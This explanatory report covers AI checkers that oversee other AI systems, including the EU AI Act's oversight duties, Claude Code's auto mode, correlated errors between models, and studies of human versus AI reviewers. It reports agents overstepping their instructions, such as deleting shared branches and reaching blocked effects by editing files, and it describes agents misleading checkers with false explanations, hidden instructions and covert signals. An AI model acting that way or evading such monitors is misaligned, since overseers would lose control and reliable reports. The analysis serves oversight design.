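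The objection is weaker for the bank than for most users of agents, because the bank's decisions are separate, a person can read the file for each one, and the bank can reverse a refusal by sending a second letter. The objection would be stronger if the bank's AI also negotiated terms, requested documents and transferred the money.

### Does the checker need an overseer too?

If the checker is itself a high-risk system, its maker must design it so that people can oversee it, and the bank must assign people to do so.

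One is as a safety component of a product covered by certain EU product safety laws, such as a lift or a medical device. The legal meaning of "safety component" is narrower than the ordinary one. Under the definition the European Union adopted in July 2026, the component must be meant to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of persons or property, or its failure must endanger them. Systems used solely for quality control unrelated to safety do not qualify. The bank's checker guards against unfair refusals and bad loans, and lending software is not a covered product. A checker that monitors an AI controlling an infusion pump could well qualify.

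The other way is through the Act's list of sensitive uses in Annex III, which includes evaluating people's creditworthiness. A checker that only confirms that each file contains a payslip might be exempt, because Article 6(3) excludes listed systems that pose no significant risk, including some that perform narrow procedural tasks. But the bank's checker judges whether each lending decision was right, which is difficult to do without evaluating the applicant's creditworthiness again.

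Another exemption in Article 6(3) covers systems that detect departures from earlier patterns of decision-making, as long as they are not meant to replace or influence a completed human assessment without proper human review. But at the bank, a machine made the assessment under review. The exemptions also never apply to a system that profiles people, and under EU law, using personal data to evaluate someone's economic situation is profiling. The bank's checker is therefore very probably high-risk. Its maker might still decide otherwise, because providers assess for themselves whether they are exempt and no authority reviews the answer beforehand, as *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) points out.

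In May 2026, the European Commission (2026) published draft guidelines on which systems are high-risk. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, human involvement does not change a system's status under the draft, because status depends on what the system is for. By the same logic, adding a checker would not lower the working AI's status. Another law firm, Cuatrecasas, notes that the draft also addresses systems that form part of a larger one whose joint outputs materially influence a decision about a person. The bank's arrangement fits that description well, so the checker's maker cannot assume that its product will be judged in isolation. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation.

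Natural persons must ultimately oversee a high-risk AI checker, so it does not require an endless chain of further checkers. A third AI could help them monitor it, and nothing in Article 14 or Article 26 prevents the same two analysts from overseeing both systems.

### How provider and deployer share the work

The Act places its main oversight duties on providers, and Gardhouse and colleagues argue that deployers have very little to do in comparison. Providers must specify oversight measures, but on this reading deployers don't clearly have to implement them. The Act's history gives this reading some support. Griesel and Matschak report that the European Parliament wanted deployers to implement oversight in accordance with Article 14 wherever they controlled the system, but that this proposal was dropped during negotiations.

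The final text is somewhat stronger, though. Article 26(1) requires deployers to follow the provider's instructions, and Article 26(3) refers to "implementing the human oversight measures indicated by the provider". If the instructions for the working AI call for two analysts to watch the refusal rates, a regulator could reasonably ask the bank to identify them.

The division is especially awkward for automation bias. Only the provider has an explicit duty to enable overseers to remain aware of the tendency. Laux and Ruschemeier observe that the provider controls only some of the causes, such as screen design and instructions, while the deployer controls others, including workload and training. If the bank cut its reviewers from three to one, a warning on the screen would do little to help the remaining reviewer.

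Laux and Ruschemeier therefore argue that the deployer has an implied duty as well. They base this on Article 26(2), which requires competent, trained and supported overseers, read together with the warning about automation bias in Article 14. They also argue that a provider cannot comply just by telling overseers that the bias exists, because Article 14 requires oversight to be effective. Both arguments are plausible, but no court has settled them.

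Enforcement would be difficult in any case, because a single bad decision rarely proves automation bias. The reviewer may have just made a mistake. Laux and Ruschemeier expect authorities to rely on experts who examine the working conditions and records, such as time stamps that show how long each review took. They also warn that, because the Act names only excessive trust in AI, providers could have a perverse incentive to design systems that make overseers too suspicious. Overseers would then overturn good decisions, which would harm the deployer and the people affected.

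A second AI complicates this because the bank's reviewers could trust either system too much. Each file they receive contains a decision that the working AI made and the checker flagged. If the reviewers agreed with every flag, they would overturn 98 correct decisions a day. The duty in Article 14(4)(b) covers over-reliance on the output of a high-risk system, so whether anyone must warn them about trusting the checker too much depends on whether the checker is high-risk.

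More detailed rules may settle some of this. The Commission plans separate guidelines on the requirements for high-risk systems and on the duties of providers and deployers. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are writing the technical standards, which Gardhouse and colleagues expected by the end of 2026. A provider that follows an official harmonised standard is presumed to comply with the requirements the standard covers. If the standard on human oversight allowed AI checkers as an oversight measure and set conditions for them, providers would have a much firmer basis for using them than the general wording of Article 14(3). Laux and Ruschemeier want the standards to refer to current research on automation bias, possibly through a checklist of causes and remedies.

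### The refusal under the GDPR

The AI Act leaves data protection law intact, so complying with the Act does not settle whether a loan refusal is "based solely on automated processing" under Article 22 of the GDPR. Laux and Ruschemeier conclude from the SCHUFA judgment that a decision can be solely automated even if the provider and deployer have met their oversight duties under the Act. The EU's data protection authorities were more hopeful in 2021, suggesting that qualified human oversight could help ensure respect for Article 22. That seems right where the oversight covers the individual decision.

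At the bank, an AI checker usually doesn't satisfy a duty of human oversight. Suppose the two analysts have everything Article 14 requires, including a checker that shows them unusual patterns and a button that halts the letters. The working AI refuses a plumber's application, the checker approves the refusal, and the letter goes out. The bank may have complied fully with the AI Act, but the refusal is still solely automated because no person considered the application.

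Limits set in advance don't change this either, since the head of lending wrote them before the plumber applied. The checker can still help by picking out refusals for a reviewer to consider properly and laying out the evidence.

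## How do layers of AI checks work, and why do they fail together?

The bank's AI checker would normally be one of several controls. The bank could apply fixed limits before the checker and monitoring after it, and it already has reviewers for the cases the checker escalates. Anthropic has described similar layered controls in detail for Claude Code, its coding agent, which edits files and runs commands on a programmer's computer.

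Claude Code originally asked for approval before it changed a file or ran a command. Users accepted 93% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and over time people stop paying close attention to what they approve. In auto mode, a second AI model approves or blocks the agent's actions instead. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced the new default for individual and team subscribers in August, and auto mode is now usually the default for interactive sessions on every plan.

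### The layers an action passes through

In one incident from Anthropic's internal log, a user asked an AI agent to "clean up old branches" (separate lines of work on a project's code). The agent listed the branches on the shared server and issued a command to delete them, although the user may have meant only the copies on their own computer.

In auto mode, Claude Code checks such a command against fixed permissions before the AI checker reviews anything. Users and organisations can forbid some actions outright and require a person's approval for others. According to Anthropic, the Claude Code software, rather than the model, enforces these rules, so nothing the agent writes can change them.

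Actions that no such rule stops fall into three tiers. The first covers tools that cannot change anything, such as those for reading and searching files, and actions the user has already allowed under narrow permissions. The second covers edits to files inside the project, which the programmer can inspect and undo later. Both go ahead without an AI check. The third covers everything else, such as deleting branches on a server, and includes most commands and web requests. These actions go to the checker. Auto mode also suspends very broad permissions, such as permission to run any Python script, because the most dangerous commands would otherwise never reach the checker.

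The checker is another Claude model, by default Claude Sonnet 5. It compares the action with more than twenty rules about what to block, then with a short list of exceptions, and then with what the user asked for. It should block the deletion because the request was vague and the damage would be irreversible. Anthropic designed the checker never to approve a few actions, such as sending code or secrets outside the organisation, even if the user asks. If the checker's server fails to return a verdict, the software denies the action. A bank that copied this design would hold back a refusal letter whenever its checker crashed.

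Some monitoring takes place after the action. When the agent delegates part of a task to a second agent, the checker reviews all of the second agent's actions before the results come back. If something looks wrong, the software attaches a warning but still passes the results on. Anthropic also has a model score some finished sessions that its safety systems flagged, based on how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user asked for it. These checks can't restore a deleted branch, but they can show what the earlier layers let through.

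Human review usually comes only after repeated blocks. When the software blocks an action, it normally doesn't interrupt the user. It tells the agent why and instructs it to look for a safer way to do the job, without trying to get round the block. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the user has to approve actions again. If no user is present at that point because the agent is running as a background job, the software shuts the process down.

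Anthropic warns that auto mode "does not guarantee safety" and advises people to keep reviewing sensitive operations themselves.

### A fast filter and a slower check

The checker works in two stages to save time and money. In the first, the model answers yes or no without reasoning and is told to err on the side of blocking. When Anthropic ran this stage on 10,000 real actions from its own staff's sessions, the model flagged 8.5% of the harmless ones. In the second stage, the model reviews only the flagged actions, using the same material but reasoning through it. This lowers the false-alarm rate to 0.4%.

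The second stage also lets more dangerous actions through, because it can release actions that the first stage flagged but never receives those that the first stage passed. Adding it can therefore only reduce the number of blocks. Based on Anthropic's figures, it releases about 95% of the false alarms, along with about 11% of the dangerous actions that the first stage had caught. On a set of just 52 real cases, the miss rate rose from 6.6% to 17%.

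The bank would face the same choice. If its checker had auto mode's first-stage false-alarm rate, it would stop 833 of the 9,800 correct decisions each day, and reviewers would need nearly 70 hours to read those files. At the final rate it would stop 39, which would take a little over three hours. Some extra misses might be acceptable if the alternative is reviewers who skim 833 files, but the bank would need to know how many extra misses there are.

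Two checks can also work the other way round, so that either one can stop a decision. This reduces misses but adds false alarms. People usually mean this arrangement when they propose another layer of safety, but a company that advertises "two-stage checking" could mean either arrangement.

### What information the checker gets

Anthropic shows the checker the user's messages and the agent's commands. It removes the agent's explanations because the agent might produce a persuasive but wrong one, such as claiming that the user had implicitly approved the action earlier. It also removes command results, including the contents of files and web pages, because an attacker can hide instructions in them. A separate scan looks for such instructions before the agent reads the results and adds a warning if it finds any.

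Anthropic found that also showing a checker the agent's explanations and the results of its commands made the checker worse at catching actions that went beyond what the user wanted. The checker missed the fewest of these actions when it was shown the commands alone, but it then blocked things that users had plainly asked for.

If the agent cancels job 123 and the user never mentioned that number, a checker that doesn't see the results can't determine whether the agent looked the number up or invented it. Anthropic has since given the checker more facts about its surroundings, such as whether code is about to go to a public or a private location and whether a command would discard unsaved work. This was the main change Anthropic made after the safety company Apollo Research attacked the system. In a retest, the checker caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed.

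When one agent delegates a task to another, its instruction takes the place of the user's message, so whatever the second agent does seems to have the user's permission. Anthropic therefore runs the checker at the point of delegation, while it is still clear that the task came from an agent.

The bank's checker could make a similar mistake even if no agent delegates to another. If the working AI writes "income verified" in its summary of a file, and the checker reads the summary instead of the payslip, the checker is relying on the system it is supposed to check.

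### A checker with no authority of its own

In auto mode, a third-tier command runs because the checker passed it. If the command does damage, it is hard to name a person who authorised that action. In November, *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) proposed the Autonomy Under Law Architecture, which is meant to ensure that there is always such a person. The architecture is a design on paper, its effect on unlawful conduct is still untested, and its creators have a patent interest in it.

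Under the proposal, an independent registry would list every AI agent and tie it to at least one identified legal person, such as a company. The registrar would know who that person is, but the public entry need not name them. A responsible person would draft or approve machine-readable contracts and mandates that state what the agent may do. A component called the legal interlock would check each action against these documents before it happened, and could allow it, deny it or escalate it to the responsible person. Some clauses are simple rules, such as a spending limit, but an AI model is needed to interpret standards, such as a ban on misleading customers.

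The proposal also includes a learned checker, which would train on the responsible person's past decisions about escalated cases and apply the same judgement at the agent's speed. Blycha and colleagues describe its output as an input to the interlock, "not a source of authority", so the checker can only restrict the agent, by holding an action back, escalating it or requesting a further approval. It can never permit something that the documents forbid. Only a person can widen the agent's powers, by approving an amendment.

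Suppose the bank's head of lending approves a clause that lets the working AI refuse applicants whose debts exceed a set share of their income. A learned checker could hold one of these refusals for a reviewer, but it could not let the working AI refuse people for a reason the head of lending had never approved. If a refused applicant asks who authorised the refusal, the bank can name the head of lending.

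This improves accountability, but it doesn't reduce the number of missed errors. The rules appear to allow the 20 wrong decisions that the bank's checker fails to hold back. Blycha and colleagues accept that a faulty learned checker can still fail in this way, and that written clauses have gaps. An agent could keep within its spending limit and deal only with approved businesses while misleading customers about prices.

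Holding back can also cause harm, since an applicant may need the money by Friday. Under the proposal, the documents can limit how far the learned checker may restrict the agent, partly because a wrongful restriction could put the company in breach of a contract.

The way the rules grow is a weaker part of the design. If the responsible person consistently approves one kind of escalated case, the learned checker can propose a clause that permits all such cases. Once the person approves the clause, those cases no longer reach anyone. This makes sense if the person reviewed the earlier cases carefully, but if they approved them without much scrutiny, the clause would make those approvals automatic.

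Under the proposal, shutdown is a legal act as well as a technical one. When the company withdraws an agent's authority, the credentials of that agent and every agent below it become invalid, and other organisations' systems reject those agents. The records show how long the agent kept running after losing its authority. If the company only ended a process on one computer, as auto mode does, no one else would know that the agent no longer acts for the company.

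### Two checks that miss the same cases

Blycha and colleagues rely on many safeguards in sequence and point out that the benefit depends on whether the safeguards fail independently. Suppose the bank buys a second AI checker that also misses 10% of wrong decisions. It rereads the 9,722 decisions that the first one passed and can stop any of them. If the two checkers' misses are independent, the second misses 10% of the 20 wrong decisions that the first one missed, so 2 of the bank's 200 wrong decisions, or 1%, get past both.

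But some errors are harder to spot than others. A forged payslip that fools one checker is more likely than an ordinary error to fool another. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, set out the standard formula for this. If the two checkers miss shares m₁ and m₂ of the errors, and the correlation between their misses is r, the share that both miss is

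m₁m₂ + r × √(m₁(1 − m₁)) × √(m₂(1 − m₂)).

The first term is the overlap expected by chance, and the second is the extra overlap. A correlation of 0 means no extra overlap. For two checkers with equal miss rates, a correlation of 1 means they miss exactly the same cases. With two miss rates of 10% and a correlation of 0.3, the result is 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.09 = 0.037, so 3.7% of the errors, or about 7 of the bank's 200, get past both checkers.

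The second checker is still useful because it cuts the missed errors from 20 to about 7, but the bank would be badly wrong to tell its regulator to expect 2. The second checker catches 90% of all errors but only 63% of those the first checker missed, because the first has already caught many of the easy ones. It would also stop up to 97 more correct decisions a day, and reviewing them would take about eight hours.

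The same issue affects the first checker's miss rate. If the bank measured the 10% on its own working AI's errors, the figure already includes any blind spots the two systems share. If the checker's maker measured it on invented errors or another AI's errors, the bank's true miss rate could be higher. Anthropic's checker missed 17% of real dangerous actions but only 5.7% of artificial attempts to leak data. The two sets differ in other ways, so shared blind spots may not explain the gap.

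Anthropic's account of the real misses suggests that an agent and its checker can fail together by taking the same vague instruction as permission. In most of the misses it examined, the checker recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to the action. A user might say "clean up the PR" (a proposed change to the code) without meaning that the agent may overwrite the project's history.

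### How alike are the mistakes of AI models?

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared more than 350 language models. They used 349 models' answers to about 12,000 multiple-choice questions from one public leaderboard, and 71 models' answers to about 14,000 questions from another. They also had 20 models rate how well résumés fitted job descriptions. On the first leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time on average, compared with 13% if they had guessed randomly among the wrong answers. On the second leaderboard, the figures were 60% and 33%.

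These percentages measure how often two models agree when both are wrong. The bank needs to know how often both are wrong, so we can't put these percentages into the formula for joint misses. They do show that models don't err at random and often give the same wrong answer.

Models from the same company, or with the same underlying architecture, agreed more on their errors. More accurate models also agreed more on their errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. A bank that picks the two best models on the market may therefore get less independence than it expects. When Kim and colleagues used some models to judge others, the judges overrated models weaker than themselves, because they marked a wrong answer as correct whenever they would have given it too.

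Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, reached similar conclusions with a different measure. Two very accurate models will agree on most questions because both are usually right, so the researchers built a score that subtracts the agreement expected from accuracy alone. It is 0 for independent models and rises as their mistakes become more alike. The researchers had nine models judge written answers from 39 other models. Every judge gave higher marks to models that resembled it, even after the researchers accounted for those models' accuracy. One judge from Alibaba's Qwen family marked a small Qwen model as 71% correct and a Llama model from Meta as 67% correct, though the Llama model was more accurate.

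They then sorted 130 models by accuracy and compared each with models of similar ability from other developers. More accurate models made more similar mistakes, and harder questions explained little of this. This is worrying for AI oversight because people are likely to rely on AI checkers most when the models are too good for people to catch their errors. However, both studies used models that are now old and relied mostly on multiple-choice questions, which are quite unlike loan files.

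Gorbett and colleagues tested more directly whether two checkers make the same mistakes. They had 15 models from five families judge whether a fixed set of statements were true, and counted how often two models accepted the same false one. They also trained simple classifiers to read each model's verdict from its internal activity instead of its written answer. With one type of classifier, the correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.36 for models in the same family and 0.26 for models in different families.

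At the bank, this difference would matter only a little. If each check has a 10% miss rate, both would miss between 8 and 9 errors a day at a correlation of 0.36, and between 6 and 7 at 0.26. In the study, same-family pairs jointly accepted 9.8% of the false statements, and different-family pairs accepted 8.9%. With the other type of classifier, different-family pairs did slightly worse, at 8.9% against 8.4%. The statements came from existing test collections, and Gorbett and colleagues warn that errors may be more correlated when one model checks another's own work.

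AI checkers that work quite differently can still make the same mistakes. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) compared two "decision models", which return probabilities for a fixed set of answers and write no text, with recent language models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek. They used about 5,000 judgements that people had also made, such as the quality of an essay or a chatbot's reply. When one decision model, Jev, was most confident but wrong, the language models gave the same wrong answer 96.0% of the time, compared with the 50.3% expected if errors were independent. For the other decision model, the figures were 86.5% and 47.9%.

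Rao and Callison-Burch also simulated a system in which, as in the bank's escalation, a decision model handled the cases it was confident about and passed the rest to a slower language model. This saved money but improved accuracy by at most 2.7 percentage points over the best single judge, even when the researchers chose the confidence cut-off with hindsight. Escalating only the cases a checker is unsure about can't catch its confident errors, which the other models tended to share.

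Some of these "errors" may not be errors, though. Among the cases that several people had rated, most of Jev's confident mistakes were on ones where the raters disagreed. Rao and Callison-Burch also suspect that the raters followed conventions missing from the AI judges' instructions. The bank could easily have this problem. If its loan officers always average seasonal income over two years but the written policy doesn't say to, both checkers will misjudge the same fruit picker.

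### What makes shared misses rarer

Buying the second checker from a different company probably helps a little, and it has no downside if the products are equally good. But making one checker more accurate can help more. If the bank kept two checkers with a correlation of 0.36 and halved the miss rate of one to 5%, shared misses would fall from between 8 and 9 to between 5 and 6. Switching to a different family of equally accurate models instead would leave between 6 and 7. Gorbett and colleagues found the same pattern when they read the models' internal activity instead of their answers. Joint acceptance of false statements fell from 13.3% to 9.1%, almost entirely because the readings were more accurate, and the errors were no less correlated.

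Adding many more models helps less than one might expect. Gorbett and colleagues cite work by Guneet Kohli, who found that a panel of nine leading AI judges carried about as much independent information as two votes.

Giving the checkers different evidence seems more promising than giving the same evidence to different models. For example, a second checker could get the payslips and bank statements without the working AI's decision or summary. Anthropic's experience with removing the agent's explanations supports this, although it tested the effect on misses and did not measure correlation. Software that adds up the debts in a file and compares the total with the working AI's figure would also help, because it fails for different reasons from a language model, such as an unexpected file format. Blycha and colleagues recommend this kind of variety, with safeguards spread across written rules,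 different models and different organisations. The results from Rao and Callison-Burch are a reason not to assume that variety works just because the designs look different.

The best advice in these studies is to measure how much the errors of the actual pair of systems overlap. Gorbett and colleagues found that the rate at which both systems accepted a false statement ranged from 0.5% to 29% across their pairs, a far bigger spread than the difference between same-family and mixed-family pairs. The bank could run both checkers on several hundred files with known errors and count how many get past both.

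The bank could also look for contradictions, which doesn't require knowing the right answers. Gorbett and colleagues gave models pairs of opposite statements, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is greater than 72". A model that accepts both must be wrong about one, and if two models both accept both statements, they share an error. The bank could ask each checker, separately, whether an applicant meets its lending rules and whether the same applicant fails them. The number of applicants for whom both checkers answer yes to both questions is only a minimum for their shared errors, because checkers that are consistently wrong in the same way never contradict themselves.

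### Who checks the checker?

If the working AI needs a checker because it makes mistakes, the checker seems to need one too, and so on without end. Blycha and colleagues quote the Roman poet Juvenal's question, "Who will guard the guards?", and cite several reasons to doubt that another AI is the answer. For example, language models score their own output more favourably than that of other models, and researchers have shown that AI agents can pass each other hidden signals in ordinary-looking text. These findings give some cause for concern about auto mode, in which one Claude model checks another. If the usual checking model is unavailable, Claude Code may use the same model that is doing the work.

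Adding more checkers can keep improving accuracy indefinitely, but it soon stops being worthwhile. The correlation between pairs of checkers isn't enough to work out how three or four would do together, so the table below uses a standard statistical model (the beta-binomial) in which some errors are harder to spot than others. Each checker misses 10% of errors overall, and the misses of any two checkers have a correlation of 0.3.

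| Number of checkers | Errors missed out of 200, if independent | Errors missed, if correlated | Share of remaining errors the last checker catches, if correlated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 20 | 90% |
| 2 | 2 | 7.4 | 63% |
| 3 | 0.2 | 3.8 | 48% |
| 4 | 0.02 | 2.3 | 39% |

Four correlated checkers do slightly worse than two independent ones, and each checker adds its own false alarms. Before buying a third checker, the bank would probably do better to have someone study the errors that got past the first two.

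The chain of checks also has to end somewhere because someone must have the authority to decide that the checking was good enough. In auto mode, it ends partly in fixed rules that no model can change and partly with the user, who takes over after repeated blocks. But if the checker wrongly passes every dangerous action, there are no blocks to count and the software never calls the user. The bank's escalation has the same flaw, since its reviewers see only what the checker stops.

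The Autonomy Under Law Architecture ends the chain with the responsible person who approved the rules. It also adds an outside check when two companies' agents deal with each other, since each company's interlock tests the transaction separately. For the most serious actions, the parties can require approval from several separately run interlocks. Blycha and colleagues compare this to a bronze tally from the ancient Chinese state of Qin, which a commander had to match with the ruler's half before he could mobilise fifty or more soldiers. When a bank refuses a loan, no second company's agent is involved unless the applicant has one, so the outside check may be missing.

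The proposal also protects escalations to the responsible person. The agent can't suppress an escalation, and if the person approves an action, the interlock carries out exactly that action. A flood of escalations leads to tighter limits on the agent or a second approver. The system records who gave each approval, so someone who approves everything without reading it can be identified later. But Blycha and colleagues say plainly that the design doesn't cover the quality of the person's judgement. The architecture can ensure that the head of lending has approved the rules and that everyone knows it, but not that she understood them.

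## Do AI checkers catch more than people do?

In the largest direct comparison so far, an AI checker caught far more dangerous commands than people did. In the study, which Anthropic published in August 2026, 1,053 paid testers working with Claude Code each encountered one planted dangerous command. The testers blocked 143 of the commands (13.6%), while auto mode's AI checker blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). But these commands were clearly dangerous, and AI checkers often miss actions that are wrong only because of something the user meant but never said.

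### One dangerous command in a long session

A research vendor recruited the testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not which behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission request with a dangerous command, which would not run even if the tester approved it, and the vendor recorded the tester's decision.

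Anthropic also reported 800 commands that only the checker blocked and 6 that only the tester blocked. The rest of the table follows by subtraction.

| | Checker blocked | Checker allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If each command had needed approval from both the tester and the checker, they would have stopped 943 commands, only 6 more than the checker stopped alone. The testers caught 13.6% of all the commands but only 6 (5%) of the 116 that the checker missed. They would have caught about 16 of those if their misses had been independent of the checker's. The testers and the checker therefore missed the same commands more often than chance would produce, as pairs of AI checkers also do.

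If the bank hired people to reread the 9,722 decisions its checker passes each day, and they too caught 5% of the remaining errors, they would spend about 810 hours finding one of the 20. Loan files differ greatly from commands, so the real rate could be much higher, but the bank should measure it before paying for a second reading.

The testers also did worse as sessions went on, blocking about 17% of the dangerous commands early on and about 5% after 50 or more requests. The checker's rate stayed the same. Fatigue is the most obvious explanation, but people who click through quickly also reach their fiftieth request sooner, which may account for some of the drop. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue and pressure to deliver rather than growing trust.

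### How much weight the study can bear

Anthropic sells the checker it was testing, which is one reason to want an independent repeat. The test also put the people at a disadvantage, because they had no projects of their own at stake and no training as overseers. It's unclear how much they knew about code, since Anthropic calls them "professional testers" in its text and "paid developers" in a chart. However, knowing that they were being evaluated may have made them more careful than usual.

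Anthropic gave no false-alarm rate for the testers or the checker in this study. A checker that blocked everything would catch every dangerous command, so a high catch rate alone doesn't prove good judgement. But an earlier version of auto mode's checker blocked only 0.4% of harmless actions by Anthropic's staff, so indiscriminate blocking probably doesn't explain the 89%.

Evidence from real use supports the same conclusion but is weaker. Anthropic had a model grade sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had already flagged. The model looked for serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a live database. It found such harm in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, though, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

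Many users had also stopped reviewing anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips all permission requests. For these users, an AI checker would be an improvement even if it were much worse than a careful person.

By Anthropic's latest count, Claude Code users rejected only 3% of single permission requests but 39% of the plans it presented for approval. This suggests that people think harder about a plan than about one more command in a long series, though some presumably rejected a plan because they wanted a different design, not because they had caught a danger.

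### Experiments in which people did better

People caught far more in two smaller experiments. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), 80 volunteers each approved or denied 12 requests from an AI agent. Half the requests broke the user's instructions, and in two thirds of those the problem was in the agent's earlier steps. For example, a user might say to send only totals, but the agent fills a report with raw invoice data and then asks to send it to an approved auditor.

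Volunteers who saw an ordinary approval request blocked 45% of the bad requests. Those who also saw the exact details of the action, the user's original instructions and a log of the agent's steps blocked 67.5%. A third group saw the same facts arranged to show the action's consequences and blocked 76%. The difference between the last two groups could be due to chance, so most of the benefit seems to have come from the extra information rather than its arrangement. The best-informed group took a median of 33 seconds per decision, twice as long as the group with the ordinary request, and refused 14% of legitimate requests, compared with 8%.

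Real approval requests often don't give users enough information about what a command would do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that flaws in user review contributed to 105 of them. Users had turned on automatic approval in 80 cases, and the request gave too little detail about the command's effects in 31. For instance, a request to run a setup script looks routine whatever code the script contains.

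The other experiment compared people with an AI checker directly. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people without a software background supervise an agent through a simulated day. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved each action, another relied on an AI reviewer, and a third wrote rules in advance. Based on the published figures, people who approved each action blocked roughly 60% of the overreaching ones, and the AI reviewer blocked about 54%. The margins of error on Yan's main comparisons were 11 or 12 percentage points, so this 6-point gap could easily be due to chance.

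The rule-writers blocked only about 40% of the overreaching actions. They could choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each kind of action, and chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. When the requests came, they approved most of the overreaching ones. A bank that relies on limits set in advance could have the same problem if its head of lending has every awkward case sent back to her.

People probably did better in these two experiments partly because bad requests were common, which makes it easier to keep looking for them. Half of the requests were bad in one experiment and more than a third in the other, whereas Anthropic's testers saw a single dangerous command, sometimes after dozens of routine ones. Hossain's volunteers also had no task besides reviewing, while Anthropic's testers were trying to get coding done.

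The bank's escalation helps its reviewers in the same way. Someone reading all 10,000 decisions would find an error in one file out of 50, while about two thirds of the 278 escalated cases contain one. But reviewers who find the checker right most of the time may start agreeing with it automatically.

### Rules that nobody wrote down

Auto mode missed 17% of 52 real dangerous actions, a less favorable result than the one it got against the testers. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. Anthropic collected some of the 52 from sessions in which an employee had refused the action, so people had caught those. Anthropic says that switching to auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully approves every action by hand.

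An independent test found far more misses. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, gave Claude Code 128 deliberately ambiguous tasks, in which the user's aim was clear but the limits were not. Auto mode let through 81% of the actions that went too far. Part of the reason was that 37% of all actions were edits to files inside the project, which the checker never reviews. When the agent couldn't find the command it expected, it often achieved the same effect by editing a file. Even among the 160 actions it did review, the checker missed 70% of those that went too far and blocked 32% of the acceptable ones. Ji and colleagues do not think the 81% figure contradicts Anthropic's 17%, because the two tests used different kinds of task.

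In November, Yang, Zhou and colleagues ran the same tasks on newer versions of three products (*Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, 2026). The checkers approved 54% of the out-of-scope actions in Claude Code, 80% in Qwen Code and 93% in OpenAI's Codex. None blocked out-of-scope actions significantly more often than acceptable ones.

OpenAI's own results for Codex are very different. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, April 2026) reports that OpenAI's checker denied 90.3% of invented cases in which an agent overstepped, and approved 99.1% of real requests from OpenAI's staff. The checker in Yang's test ran on a different model, but the choice of test cases probably matters much more. Buyers who see an advertised catch rate should ask what cases it was measured on.

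Yang and colleagues traced most of the misses to unstated rules. Of the 143 out-of-scope actions, 132 broke rules that appeared neither in the user's request nor in any results the agent had received. In one task, a user asked the agent to delete old files for a range of tickets. Under the test's answer key, the agent could delete only that user's own files, but the request didn't include this limit. When the researchers added the missing rules to the requests, miss rates fell from 67–92% to 8–26%, and false alarms fell to 2% or 3%. With the rules included, none of the three agents attempted an out-of-scope action in 384 fresh runs. Without the rules, giving the checkers stronger models didn't reliably help.

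So a stranger reviewing the original requests would probably have missed many of these actions too. The user who made the request might have caught them, because she knew whose files she meant. The researchers didn't test this, and a user tired of approval prompts could still click "approve" on the deletion of a colleague's files.

Even a checker that has been given the rules may not apply them. Codex's checker gives separate ratings for how clearly the user authorised an action and how risky the action is. In one run with the rules included, it rated 30 out-of-scope actions as poorly authorised but only medium risk. It approved 16 of them, nearly always describing the effect as small or reversible. A bank's checker could likewise identify that a loan breaks the lending rules but approve it because the amount is small.

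### Overseers in hiring and lending

The bank's reviewers judge applicants instead of commands. The best evidence on this kind of work comes from an experiment with 1,411 hiring and banking professionals in Italy and Germany, which Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre describe in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. Each professional made twelve choices, each between two applicants. The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed sums or decided how much of a loan to repay, and the professionals earned more if they chose someone who had done well or repaid generously.

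One group chose without AI. A second group got recommendations from a "generic" AI that strongly favoured men and mildly favoured Germans, and a third got them from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality. The researchers told participants which AI they had, and warned those with the generic one that relying on it could lead them to discriminate.

Participants were no more likely to follow the fair AI than the generic one. Those without an AI tended to favour women. The fair AI removed this preference, while the generic AI led participants to discriminate against both women and Italian applicants. Having a professional make the final choice did not remove the AI's bias, even after an explicit warning.

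However, even when the AI clearly favored one applicant, participants chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, although most would have earned more by always following its recommendation. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore describe the result as algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take a machine's advice, rather than automation bias. For oversight, it matters more whether people reject bad advice more often than good advice, and these participants didn't. A reviewer who overturns a fifth of all decisions regardless of merit isn't a useful check on the AI.

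In interviews afterwards, participants said they would put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness, and they wanted clearer guidance on when to override the AI. The longer report on the project, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025), recommends giving decision-makers data on their own performance and biases. A reviewer at the bank could then see whether she overturns refusals more readily for some groups of applicants than for others.

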